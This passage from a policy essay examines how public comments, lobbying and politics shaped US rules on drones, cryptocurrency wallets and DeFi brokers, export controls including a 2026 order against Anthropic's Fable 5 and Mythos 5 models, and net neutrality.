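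The FAA also had reasons to retreat that did not depend on the 53,000 comments. Companies it had brought together in early 2020 to develop the internet service reported serious difficulties, such as having to write technical specifications for drones that nobody had designed yet. The FAA was counting on such companies to run the service at no cost to the government, so their doubts alone might have ended it. Some police forces had said that radio broadcasts would be enough for the time being. Before the proposal, an advisory committee had failed to agree on whether to use broadcasts or the internet.

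The results fit the view that agencies respond to reasons. The FAA rejected hobbyists' most popular demand, which was to be left alone. The objections to the internet requirement succeeded because they included facts about coverage, security and cost that the FAA could not easily answer. The number of affected parties probably helped too, because the FAA needed hobbyists to cooperate. AAAE's *FAA Releases Long-Awaited UAS Remote ID Final Rule* reports that many airport executives expected the cost of internet transmission to deter people from complying.

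### Private cryptocurrency wallets, 2020-2024

Owners of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin control it with a secret code called a private key. Some leave the key with an exchange or another company, in a "hosted" wallet. Others keep it themselves, in software or on paper, which regulators call an "unhosted" wallet. Two people with unhosted wallets can pay each other without going through a bank or other company that could report the payment.

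The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that fights money laundering, wanted to know more about money moving in and out of these wallets. On 18 December 2020 it filed a proposed rule, *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020). Banks and money services businesses, a category that includes many exchanges, would have to report transactions of more than $10,000 with unhosted wallets. They would also have to keep records of transactions above $3,000 and collect details of the other party. FinCEN pointed to at least 17 transactions of more than $10,000 between US financial institutions and wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation.

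The proposal imposed no duties on wallet owners, but it would affect them whenever they dealt with an exchange. Critics quoted in Unchained's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Reporting Requirements for Unhosted Wallets* compared the reports to a warrantless search of private financial records.

#### Fifteen days over Christmas

FinCEN allowed 15 days for comments, with a deadline of 4 January, though it later gave the closing date as 7 January. JD Supra's *Pumping the Brakes* notes that the 15 days included two weekends and the year-end holidays. FinCEN argued that national security made the matter urgent and that it had already consulted the industry. It also claimed that the foreign affairs and good cause exemptions meant it did not have to take comments at all. President Trump had 33 days left in office when FinCEN filed the proposal, and a normal comment period would have left no time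 to finish the rule.

By the end of 7 January, FinCEN had received 7,506 comments from companies, academics, trade groups, software developers and individual cryptocurrency owners. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, wrote to the Treasury secretary and organised a petition. The Blockchain Association (2021), another trade group, argued that a 15-day comment period was too short to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act. It cited a 2020 court ruling that a rule does not qualify for the foreign affairs exemption merely because it involves foreign affairs. The group could have made this its main argument in a lawsuit if FinCEN had issued the rule that month.

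Instead, FinCEN reopened the comment period on 15 January, five days before the change of president. FinCEN (2021) gave people 15 more days to comment on the proposed duty to report large transactions. It allowed 45 days for the duties to keep records and identify the other party, because these were more complicated and comments had raised "various issues" with them. It still called the rule vital for closing a loophole. Both periods ran past 20 January, so the officials who wanted the rule gave up their chance to finish it.

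#### Comments, lawsuits or a new president?

The incoming administration extended the deadline again, to 29 March, in a third FinCEN notice. The proposal later reappeared on the Treasury's list of planned regulations, as CoinDesk's *The Unhosted Crypto Wallet Rule Is Back* reported, but FinCEN never issued a final rule. The Treasury Department's *Semiannual Agenda* (2024) dates the proposal's withdrawal to 12 April 2024 and gives no reason. News reports often date it to August 2024, because the public learned of it when the agenda was published on 16 August.

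The change of president is the simplest explanation for why little happened for three years. CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) said the proposal had "arguably been dead for years". CryptoGlobe's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Controversial Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* (2024) also credited the new administration and the longer comment period. Michael Mosier, a former acting director of FinCEN, gave a different reason: officials had come to see the need to adapt rules to new technology instead of relying on old frameworks.

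The threat of a lawsuit explains the first extension better than the change of president does, since the old president was still in office at the time. FinCEN's weakest point was its procedure, and the obvious remedy was to allow more time for comments. A new act that widened FinCEN's powers over digital currencies on 1 January 2021 may also have contributed. FinCEN invited comments on how it planned to use those powers. The act made the rule easier to defend in court in one respect, but it also gave FinCEN another reason to wait.

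The agenda that recorded the withdrawal also listed a plan to revise and repropose a related 2020 rule on records of cryptocurrency transfers, and the same administration wrote the broker tax rule. The withdrawal therefore did not simply reflect greater sympathy for cryptocurrency. Officials may have found something wrong with this particular proposal, perhaps because of the comments, but they never explained their decision.

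Most likely, the legal objections delayed the rule until the administration changed, and the new officials had no strong wish to revive it. If President Trump had won in 2020, FinCEN could have finished a better-prepared version within a few months. The case therefore favours the political view, in which the objections mattered because they caused delay. It is much weaker evidence that the number of comments mattered, because a single well-argued letter about the 15-day comment period might have caused the same delay as 7,506 comments.

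### Tax reporting by cryptocurrency brokers, 2023-2025

US brokers must tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what their customers sell and for how much. In 2021 Congress extended the definition of a broker to anyone paid to provide services "effectuating transfers of digital assets" for others. On 29 August 2023 the IRS and the Treasury proposed rules to apply the new definition.

The definition applied fairly clearly to an exchange that holds its customers' assets, but it was much harder to apply to decentralised finance, or DeFi. A DeFi trader keeps the private key and uses software that swaps one asset for another automatically. No company holds the assets, and several parties may provide the software for a trade. The proposal would have covered many of these parties if they were in a position to know who was trading. The IRS estimated that the whole proposal would affect 600 to 9,500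 brokers and 13 to 16 million customers.

The IRS received over 44,000 comments, according to its final rule on DeFi, *Gross Proceeds Reporting by Brokers* (2024). Regulations.gov showed more than 125,000 because it added up the number of submissions each commenter claimed to be sending, whether or not they were actually sent. Comment counts were an even bigger problem in the fight over net neutrality.

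#### What the IRS changed

In July 2024 the IRS finished the rules for companies that hold customers' assets or trade directly with customers, but postponed the DeFi part because it wanted more time to consider the comments. It also made some concessions to those companies. Crowe's *Digital asset broker reporting rules finalized* describes a rule commenters had asked for, which stops two brokers from reporting the same sale, and simpler reporting for some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value).

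The DeFi rule followed on 30 December 2024. To decide who should report, the IRS divided a trade into three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Did the final rule make its providers brokers? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A website or app where the customer chooses and confirms a trade | Yes |
| Application | Software that carries out the swap automatically | No, unless they also provide the interface |
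| Settlement | A network of computers that records the trade | No, unless they also provide the interface |

The IRS chose the interface because its providers deal most directly with customers and do work similar to an ordinary stockbroker's. That choice made the rule much narrower than the proposal. The IRS also moved the start date for DeFi sales from 2025 to 2027. The new date was 24 months after publication, within the 18 to 24 months commenters had most often requested.

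Many commenters on the IRS's cryptocurrency broker rule wanted an exemption but did not get it. Some argued that Congress had meant "broker" to cover only agents, who act on a customer's behalf. Others argued that such an important policy needed clearer permission from Congress, or that the rule violated constitutional rights to free speech and privacy. The IRS answered these arguments at length and rejected them, as agencies usually did in the Mercatus Center's study.

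Commenters also warned that software providers who never held a customer's money would have to build expensive systems to collect personal information. The IRS agreed that the rule would impose costs, but replied that a business's choice of technology should not excuse it from reporting. The IRS also expected the reports to reduce tax evasion. The comments changed whom the rule covered and when it began, but not the decision to regulate DeFi.

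#### Why Congress stepped in

Congress then cancelled the DeFi rule under the Congressional Review Act, and President Trump signed the resolution. The IRS removed the rule from its regulations on 11 July 2025 (IRS, *Gross Proceeds Reporting by Brokers*, 2025). No DeFi broker had to report a sale under it. The resolution did not cover the July 2024 rule for other brokers.

Some senators had objected to the new definition well before the 44,000 comments arrived. In August 2021, two years before the proposal, Senator Pat Toomey complained that the definition was too broad and would catch people who never controlled a customer's assets. Other senators discussed an amendment to narrow it, and two bills in the next Congress would also have limited it. The comment campaign may have kept attention on the issue or strengthened the case for repeal.

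The rule's timing mattered more than anything in the docket. The IRS published it three weeks before President Biden left office. Biden could have vetoed the resolution if Congress had passed it during his term, but his successor was willing to sign it.

Of the four cases, this one is the clearest evidence for the political view, but it supports only the part about elected allies, not the part about the number of comments. Once Congress and the president agreed with the result commenters wanted, the commenters no longer needed to persuade the IRS or a court with the legal arguments the IRS had rejected.

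### Why the outcomes differed

| | Organic food | Drones | Wallets | DeFi brokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 275,603 | About 53,000 | 7,506 by 7 January 2021 | Over 44,000 on the whole broker proposal |
| Who had to comply | Organic farmers and processors | Manufacturers and people flying registered drones | Banks and money services businesses | Providers of trading websites and apps |
| Narrower fix | Bar three practices | Keep only the radio broadcast | Keep only the reports of large transactions | Cover only the interface |
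| Agency's commitment | Strong for a standard, weak for the three practices | Strong for identification, weak for the internet | Strong until January 2021 | Strong until January 2025 |
| Timing | Second draft after two years | One year from proposal to final rule | Proposed 33 days before a new president | Finished three weeks before a new president |
| Elected politicians | Congress had ordered a standard | Congress had supported identification | Congress had just widened FinCEN's powers | Senators had objected since 2021 |
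| Outcome | Changed | Changed | Withdrawn | Changed and delayed, then cancelled |
| View it favours | Numbers, on a question of values | Reasons, helped by the number of affected parties | Political pressure, through delay | Political pressure, through Congress |

The number of comments does not predict the result. The wallet proposal drew the fewest and was the only one an agency withdrew without replacing. The broker proposal drew about six times as many, and the IRS still went ahead with it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they agree with the statistical studies.

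Whether an agency could narrow its rule mattered more. USDA, the FAA and the IRS each gave up a disputed part of a rule and kept its main purpose. FinCEN could have done the same by finishing only the simpler reports of large transactions, which it had separated from the more complicated duties when it reopened the comment period. Comments seem to work better for removing a dispensable part of a rule than for stopping the whole rule. The two rules that disappeared did so only after the officials who wanted them had lost power.

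The same administration tried to finish both the drone and wallet rules in its last weeks. The FAA had spent a year on its rule and could publish a long response to the comments, which would help it in court, while FinCEN had left itself a month. A late rule can still last. USDA finished the organic standard a month before President Clinton left office, and it survived under his successor. The department had already given its main critics most of what they wanted, so the next administration had less reason to reopen the question.

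The comparison gives some support to the view that the number of directly affected parties determines how much comments change a rule. Organic farmers and drone owners had to comply themselves, and the agencies changed the substance of both rules in response to comments. In the two cryptocurrency cases, companies had to comply while most users felt only indirect effects, and opponents needed a change of government to win outright. But this may be a coincidence, since there are only two cases of each kind and they differ in many other ways.

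In all four cases, commenters had at least some of the regulated businesses on their side. Some food processors disliked the organic bans, but much of the organic industry wanted them. Drone companies also had doubts about the internet requirement, and cryptocurrency companies led the opposition to the wallet and broker rules. None of these cases shows whether the public can change a rule against the wishes of the firms that must comply, which would be harder.

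## Export controls on foreign researchers, hacking software and an AI model

The rules on food, drones and cryptocurrency came from four agencies, so the differences between them may reflect the agencies as much as the comments. Export controls allow a closer comparison because the Commerce Department made all the decisions. In 2005 it considered tighter limits on what foreign researchers could learn in US laboratories, and in 2015 it proposed limits on exports of hacking software. Many universities and companies would have had to comply, and both times the department asked for public comments and then backed down. In June 2026 it ordered one company, the AI developer Anthropic, to cut off foreigners' access to two new models. It reversed that order too, within three weeks, although there was no docket for public comments.

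### Exports that never leave the country

US export controls grew out of the shortages and rivalries that followed the Second World War, and their main purpose has long been to keep militarily useful technology from rival countries. They cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Officials call this a deemed export. For example, a laboratory in Ohio may need a licence before a foreign engineer can study the plans of a controlled machine there.

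Unlike most agencies, the Commerce Department can change rules like these without first inviting comments, because Congress has exempted export control from the relevant parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. This exemption is broader than the one for foreign affairs because the department doesn't have to show that a particular rule involves foreign affairs. The current statute, which dates from 2018, also exempts export control from the Act's sections on court review. An exporter who thinks a control is arbitrary therefore can't bring the usual lawsuit, the threat of which makes other agencies careful about answering comments.

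Congress first granted the exemption in 1949. It saw export control as a temporary extension of wartime emergency measures, closely tied to foreign policy and national security. By 1991 the temporary programme was more than 40 years old, and ACUS recommended repealing the exemption. ACUS thought much of the department's work resembled ordinary licensing, and the narrower foreign affairs exemption would still have protected the sensitive cases.

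Congress kept the exemption anyway. The older law, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, encouraged publishing export rules in draft for public comment "to the extent practicable". The 2018 section on procedure omits this provision, but requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations.

One part of the 2018 law does require a comment period, during the process the government must run to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. But the same section of the U.S. Code lets the department impose interim controls, for example by "informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter. Lawyers could argue over whether the department can send such a letter before the comment period or only after it.

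The department can usually choose whether to request comments on an export control. It may be most likely to do so when its officials have doubts about a proposal, and if so, comments will seem more persuasive than they are.

### Foreign researchers, 2005-2006

The idea of tightening the rules on foreign researchers came from the department's inspector general, who reported in March 2004 that existing policy could let foreign nationals from countries of concern gain access to controlled technology inside the US. A year later the department issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency describes what it is considering and asks for views before it proposes a rule. The department used the notice to ask universities, companies and government laboratories how the recommended changes would affect them.

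The department determined a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a scientist born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen counted as Canadian. Among other changes, the inspector general wanted to use country of birth instead, so the same scientist would have counted as Iranian.

Another proposed change concerned the definition of the "use" of a technology, which the regulations gave as its operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. Universities took this to mean that they needed a licence only when a foreigner received the know-how for all six. The inspector general wanted to replace "and" with "or". A student who only operated a controlled instrument might then have needed a licence.

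The department received 311 comments, which ran to 1,176 pages according to AIP's *Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Deemed Export Regulations* (2006). The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006) reports 188 commenters, including 88 academic institutions, 25 trade associations, 22 companies and 20 academic associations. Three members of Congress and two foreign governments also commented. Only 14 commenters were individuals, so this was at most coordinated lobbying rather than a mass comment campaign.

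Nearly all commenters opposed the birthplace test. Companies warned that sorting employees by birthplace could break US and foreign anti-discrimination and privacy laws. Many commenters argued that people declare loyalty to a country by taking its citizenship, not by being born there. They also pointed out that the inspector general had found no illegal transfers of "use" technology to foreigners.

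Their case against changing "and" to "or" was less consistent. Some companies said the change would hardly affect them because they already read the definition that way. Universities predicted a flood of licence applications, and many said how many foreigners they employed, but generally not how many pieces of controlled equipment they had. Without that figure, nobody could work out how many new licences the change would require.

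The commenters won on both points. On 31 May 2006, 14 months after asking for views, the department withdrew the notice. It explained that its citizenship policy put "declarative assertion of affiliation over the mere geographical circumstances of birth", which the commenters had also argued for. It also kept the definition of "use". Some commenters had asked it to abolish the whole deemed-export rule. The department replied that this was outside the scope of its review and passed their letters to a new advisory committee.

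The department changed course and explained its reasons at length, although it faced little pressure from courts to listen. This suggests that agencies may heed good arguments even without such pressure, but the department gave up very little here. The recommendations came from an auditor, the department had never formally proposed them, and withdrawing the notice left its existing policy unchanged.

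### Hacking software, 2015-2022

The proposal on hacking software carried more weight because the US had already agreed to its substance with other governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a multinational export-control agreement whose members include the US, Russia and EU countries. In 2013 the members decided to require licences for exports connected with "intrusion software", a category aimed at the spyware that governments plant on people's computers and phones (Privacy International, *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, 2015).

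On 20 May 2015, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. According to the summary on Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security May 20, 2015* (2015), the rule covered any system "specially designed for the generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with, intrusion software". It also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such software.

#### How the wording caught defenders

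Security researchers look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. A researcher who finds one usually has to prove that it is dangerous by working out how an attacker could break in, and often by writing code that does so. The researcher then sends this information to the maker, who may be in another country. In a written rule, this is hard to distinguish from exporting the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software.

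Deemed export rules made the problem worse, because an American company under attack might have needed a licence before its staff could discuss the attacker's methods with a foreign colleague in the same office. The rules would not have slowed attackers, so every week of waiting would have helped them.

The department took comments for two months and received almost 300. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, published a joint comment from civil-society groups and the computer scientist Collin Anderson. Even Privacy International, which campaigns against government surveillance and had good reason to want spyware controlled, thought the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research. It urged technologists and academics to submit comments.

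The final rule (Federal Register, 2022) groups the objections to the draft into three categories. Commenters said the draft covered more than intended and described the technology inaccurately. They also said it would have required licences for many legitimate transactions that improve security, and that its control on knowledge about developing intrusion software could have crippled honest research.

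#### Back to Wassenaar

The department could have narrowed its own draft, but the troublesome wording came from the international text. The US therefore dropped the draft and went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. Its team of technical experts included Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who had helped set up programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

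The members published new wording in December 2017. It aimed the controls more precisely at the "command and control" tools that direct malicious software. It exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It also exempted products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

The department took nearly four more years to put the new text into US law. In October 2021 it issued an interim final rule, with a general permission to export the controlled items to most destinations. The rule drew only 12 comments, presumably because the exemptions had already satisfied most of the people who wrote in 2015.

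The 12 comments still had some effect. The department delayed the rule by 45 days, added a detailed list of what counts as a "government end user", and clarified a passage whose double negatives had confused readers. It refused to drop a requirement that exporters sometimes check whether a foreign researcher is working for the government of a listed country before sharing controlled items. One company thought this would discourage cooperation across borders, but the department thought that without the check, those governments could get the tools through intermediaries.

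Another commenter said the department had grossly underestimated compliance costs at $2,520 a year. The department answered that no commenter had offered data or another figure, and that its advisory committees had helped produce the estimate. Supplier quotes like those in the delivery-robot example would have been harder to dismiss.

Of the cases so far, this one best fits the view that agencies respond to reasons. Officials trying to control spyware had written a rule that would have hampered the people who defend against it, and commenters pointed this out. Fewer than 300 comments led the US to return to an international negotiation, while 44,000 comments on cryptocurrency brokers did not persuade the IRS to exempt decentralised finance.

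The department directly credits the comments in its account, but it also mentions extensive meetings with security companies, banks and other parts of government. Some of those meetings may have mattered more than the comments. The department still imposed export controls on hacking tools, but in a narrower version that came seven years after the first draft.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

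On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one frontier AI model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. An unnamed official later told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

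Three days after the release, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the US. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

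Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick cited the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. In its own tests, several weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws. The company stood to benefit from that result, but many independent security experts took the same view.

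#### Is using a model an export?

The letter stretched the law in at least two places. It relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but it applied to foreign nationals of every country. It also assumed that letting someone use a model amounts to exporting it, which Harvard Law Review questions. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

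The department would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review still finds the argument weak, because the department does not count handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A Biden-era rule, written mainly for AI chips, would have put model weights on the control list, but the department rescinded it in May 2025.

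The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. Because ordinary court review was unavailable, Anthropic had more reason to negotiate than to sue.

#### Eighteen days

By the evening of Sunday 14 June, more than 40 security professionals had signed an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Two days later, over 100 had signed. The signatories asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the bypass gave attackers no real help.

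On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also wrote to Lutnick. They asked for the order's legal basis, the technical evidence, the conditions for restoring access, and whether other companies' models could be next, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) from Sam Liccardo's office. They did not ask for the order to end, but they requested an answer by 26 June.

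Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, and the two sides kept talking. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). About 100 US organisations regained access. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5".

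In return, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised government testers early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, rapid warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended work the two sides were already doing. Lutnick's letter lifting the ban on Fable 5 cited the company's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report covered in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

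#### From Wassenaar to Fable

Moussouris, who signed the open letter, took part in both disputes, and the department dealt with the same kind of objection differently each time. She sits on one of the department's technical advisory committees. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report in private, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the order repeated the mistake of 2013, harming defenders without slowing attackers. She predicted that foreign models beyond the reach of US law would match Fable 5 within months.

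She also wrote that the behaviour in the report was ordinary defensive work, and warned that any attempt to block it would only make the model worse at defence. The settlement included such an attempt. Defenders got the model back in 2026 with a filter that interrupts their work more often, whereas in 2017 they had won a written exemption for it.

Moussouris may have overestimated the damage, and Anthropic says it will keep refining the filter. But the deal gave both parties what they most wanted. The government got an answer to the Amazon report and Anthropic got a product on sale, while users who had no part in the talks bore some of the harm.

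### The case for speed and the case for a public process

The government's argument for acting by letter starts from the fact that it cannot take back a capability once a rival has it. Hoefer (2026) mostly favours clearer public standards, but concedes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that officials trying to prevent irreversible harm may reasonably decide not to wait for certainty. During a 60-day comment period, the models would have remained available, and a public notice explaining the danger would have revealed the weakness before anyone had fixed it.

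Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told members the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and that such letters, unlike licences, don't need sign-off from other departments. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers at the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the reason for treating the case as an emergency is less clear, though the researchers may have been judging the safeguards as a whole rather than the particular bypass.

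Critics of the letter mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic says so itself, but wants a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Hoefer worries that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that enough of them will amount to an industry-wide rule that nobody proposed.

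The R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. A model that anyone can reach over the internet has no such chokepoint.

The department has not explained a choice that underlies the procedural dispute. Hoefer distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do from controlling it because it has a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models is close to decisive under the first approach but irrelevant under the second, which could require a licence for nearly every frontier AI model.

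Outsiders could have helped with the first approach, since it depends on what other models around the world can do. In 1991 ACUS recommended that the department take comments on the very similar question of whether a controlled product is already available from foreign sources. Where time was short, ACUS suggested asking for comments after the decision. The department could have done this in June 2026 by publishing its reasoning and inviting replies once the immediate risk had passed, much as it did with its interim rule on hacking software. Although the need for speed can justify a letter on a Friday afternoon, it is a poor reason for publishing no standard in the weeks that followed.

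### Does one affected company mean private bargaining?

| | Foreign researchers | Hacking software | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of action | Advance notice | Proposed rule, then interim and final rules | Is-informed letter |
| Who had to comply | Universities, laboratories and companies | Security companies and researchers | One company |
| In force before anyone could object? | No | No | Yes |
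| Who was heard | 188 commenters, mostly institutions | Senders of almost 300 comments, plus industry and other agencies in meetings | Anthropic, in talks |
| Time to reversal | 14 months | About two and a half years to new wording, seven to a final rule | 18 days |
| Department's stated reason | The comments and its own review | The comments | Anthropic's work on the risks |
| What opponents got | No change to the rules | Exemptions for defensive work | Access, with a stricter filter |

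The table fits the claim that officials bargain privately when few parties must comply. The department negotiated with a single company through meetings and letters, but used a docket when dealing with hundreds of universities or security researchers. If the official quoted by Axios was right, private bargaining over Fable 5 had begun and failed before the order came.

The number of companies probably mattered because the department can notify one firm by letter in an afternoon, but would struggle to write to every laboratory that employs a foreigner or every researcher who might report a flaw. When an order exists only as a letter, the recipient is the natural party to talk to.

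Urgency is a rival explanation that three cases can't rule out. In 2005 and 2015, nobody thought disaster might follow within days. If officials had feared an immediate danger from a product sold by a thousand firms, they might have banned it at once by regulation, which the exemption allows, and then dealt privately with the largest sellers. A slow, routine rule that applied to only one or two AI companies would be a better test.

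The 18 days this reversal took are hard to compare with the earlier 14 months. The old rules stayed in force while the department considered the earlier proposals, so the wait harmed nobody. This time Anthropic and its users were losing something every day, and the company had strong reasons to settle quickly on terms it might have resisted in a slower process. Anthropic was the only affected party, but that did not let it dictate the result, just as small numbers had not let chemical makers dictate EPA's testing rules.

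It is unclear how much the two public letters contributed. The first talks took place the day after the security experts published their letter, but according to Moussouris's article, Anthropic was already on its way to Washington. The partial clearance came on the day by which the four House members had asked for a reply, which may be a coincidence. Both letters could have strengthened Anthropic's negotiating position by showing officials that the order would be hard to defend. In his public statements, Lutnick credits only the work with the company.

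The experts' letter fits poorly with Olson's logic, since over 100 busy professionals organised within four days on behalf of a product most of them did not own. They had no docket in which officials had asked for their evidence and would normally respond to it. In the hacking-software case, the same profession had such a docket, although the law did not require one, and used it to change an international agreement.

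Future bargaining may be even less public. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's June 2026 order on AI. A company that wants to avoid such limits will negotiate before it releases a model, so there may be no letter for outsiders to protest against.

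## Net neutrality and the credibility of comment counts

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful data alike, regardless of its sender or content. A provider that follows this principle does not block or slow particular websites, or charge some of them for a faster route to customers.

Net neutrality rules bind internet providers, and the largest US providers have fought them. The users and website owners who stand to benefit vastly outnumber the providers. In the organic food, drone and cryptocurrency cases, some of the regulated businesses sided with the commenters, so net neutrality is a harder test of what a large public response can do. It also tests whether comment counts can be trusted, because most of the comments in the largest US docket were fake.

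### Three decisions on one question

In January 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination by internet providers. In May the FCC proposed replacements that stayed within the limits the court had set. Providers could not block websites, but they would otherwise only have to act in a "commercially reasonable" way, which left room for paid fast lanes. The FCC also asked whether it should reclassify internet access under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies and would support stricter rules.

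The final version, the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), took the stricter option. It banned blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes, and reclassified internet access. The FCC wrote that "nearly 4 million commenters" had informed the decision. Its chairman, Tom Wheeler, said the commenters had overwhelmingly favoured an open internet and that the FCC had "adjusted our approach based on the public record".

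The FCC received about four million comments on net neutrality. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2015) gives 3.7 million by 15 September 2014, with more arriving later. But one person can send several comments, and by some estimates only about half of the comments were unique. The exact split of opinion among commenters was also disputed, although the FCC was confident that a majority wanted it to act.

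India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, received two waves of messages. In spring 2015 it asked how to regulate online services such as messaging apps, and a volunteer campaign called Save the Internet generated more than a million emails in favour of net neutrality. In December TRAI asked more narrowly whether mobile companies could charge different prices for data depending on the website. Facebook had an interest in the answer because its Free Basics service gave phone users free access to a selection of sites. Facebook prompted its Indian users to send TRAI a ready-made message supporting the service.

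TRAI, India's telecom regulator, counted about 2.4 million responses to the second consultation, about 1.9 million of which supported Facebook's Free Basics. It complained that these messages did not answer its questions, and accused Facebook of turning the exercise into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". In February 2016, TRAI banned charging different prices for data based on content, with narrow exceptions such as emergencies.

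In 2017 the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, who had voted against the 2015 rules, proposed to repeal them. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* counted 21.7 million online comments between 27 April and 30 August. Higher totals also circulate, partly because people kept commenting after August. Next TV's *FCC Net Neutrality Docket Heats Up...Again* gives 23,953,021 as of February 2020. The FCC voted for repeal on 14 December 2017, and its order appeared in the Federal Register as *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018).

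| | US, 2014-2015 | India, 2015-2016 | US, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Nearly 4 million | About 2.4 million on pricing, after more than 1 million in the earlier consultation | About 22 million |
| What most comments asked for | Net neutrality | Free Basics, in the consultation on pricing | Unclear, because most were fake |
| Who ran the regulator | A Democratic majority | An authority without party seats | A Republican majority |
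| Position of the government | The president urged strict rules | Ministers had spoken up for net neutrality | The president had promoted an opponent of the rules to chairman |
| Outcome | Stricter rules than first proposed | A ban on pricing by content | Repeal |

### What the numbers explain

The FCC's five commissioners split three to two along party lines on net neutrality in both 2015 and 2017, so anyone who knew which party held the majority could have predicted both decisions. The number of comments rose more than fivefold between the two votes, but that increase was no guide to the outcome of the second, which reversed the 2015 policy.

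The statute had not changed, so the law does not explain the reversal either. Courts upheld both the 2015 rules and most of the 2017 repeal under Chevron deference. A Democratic majority at the FCC restored the rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, relying on *Loper Bright*, which had ended that deference. Unless Congress acts or another court disagrees, the FCC cannot adopt the same rules again, however many comments support them.

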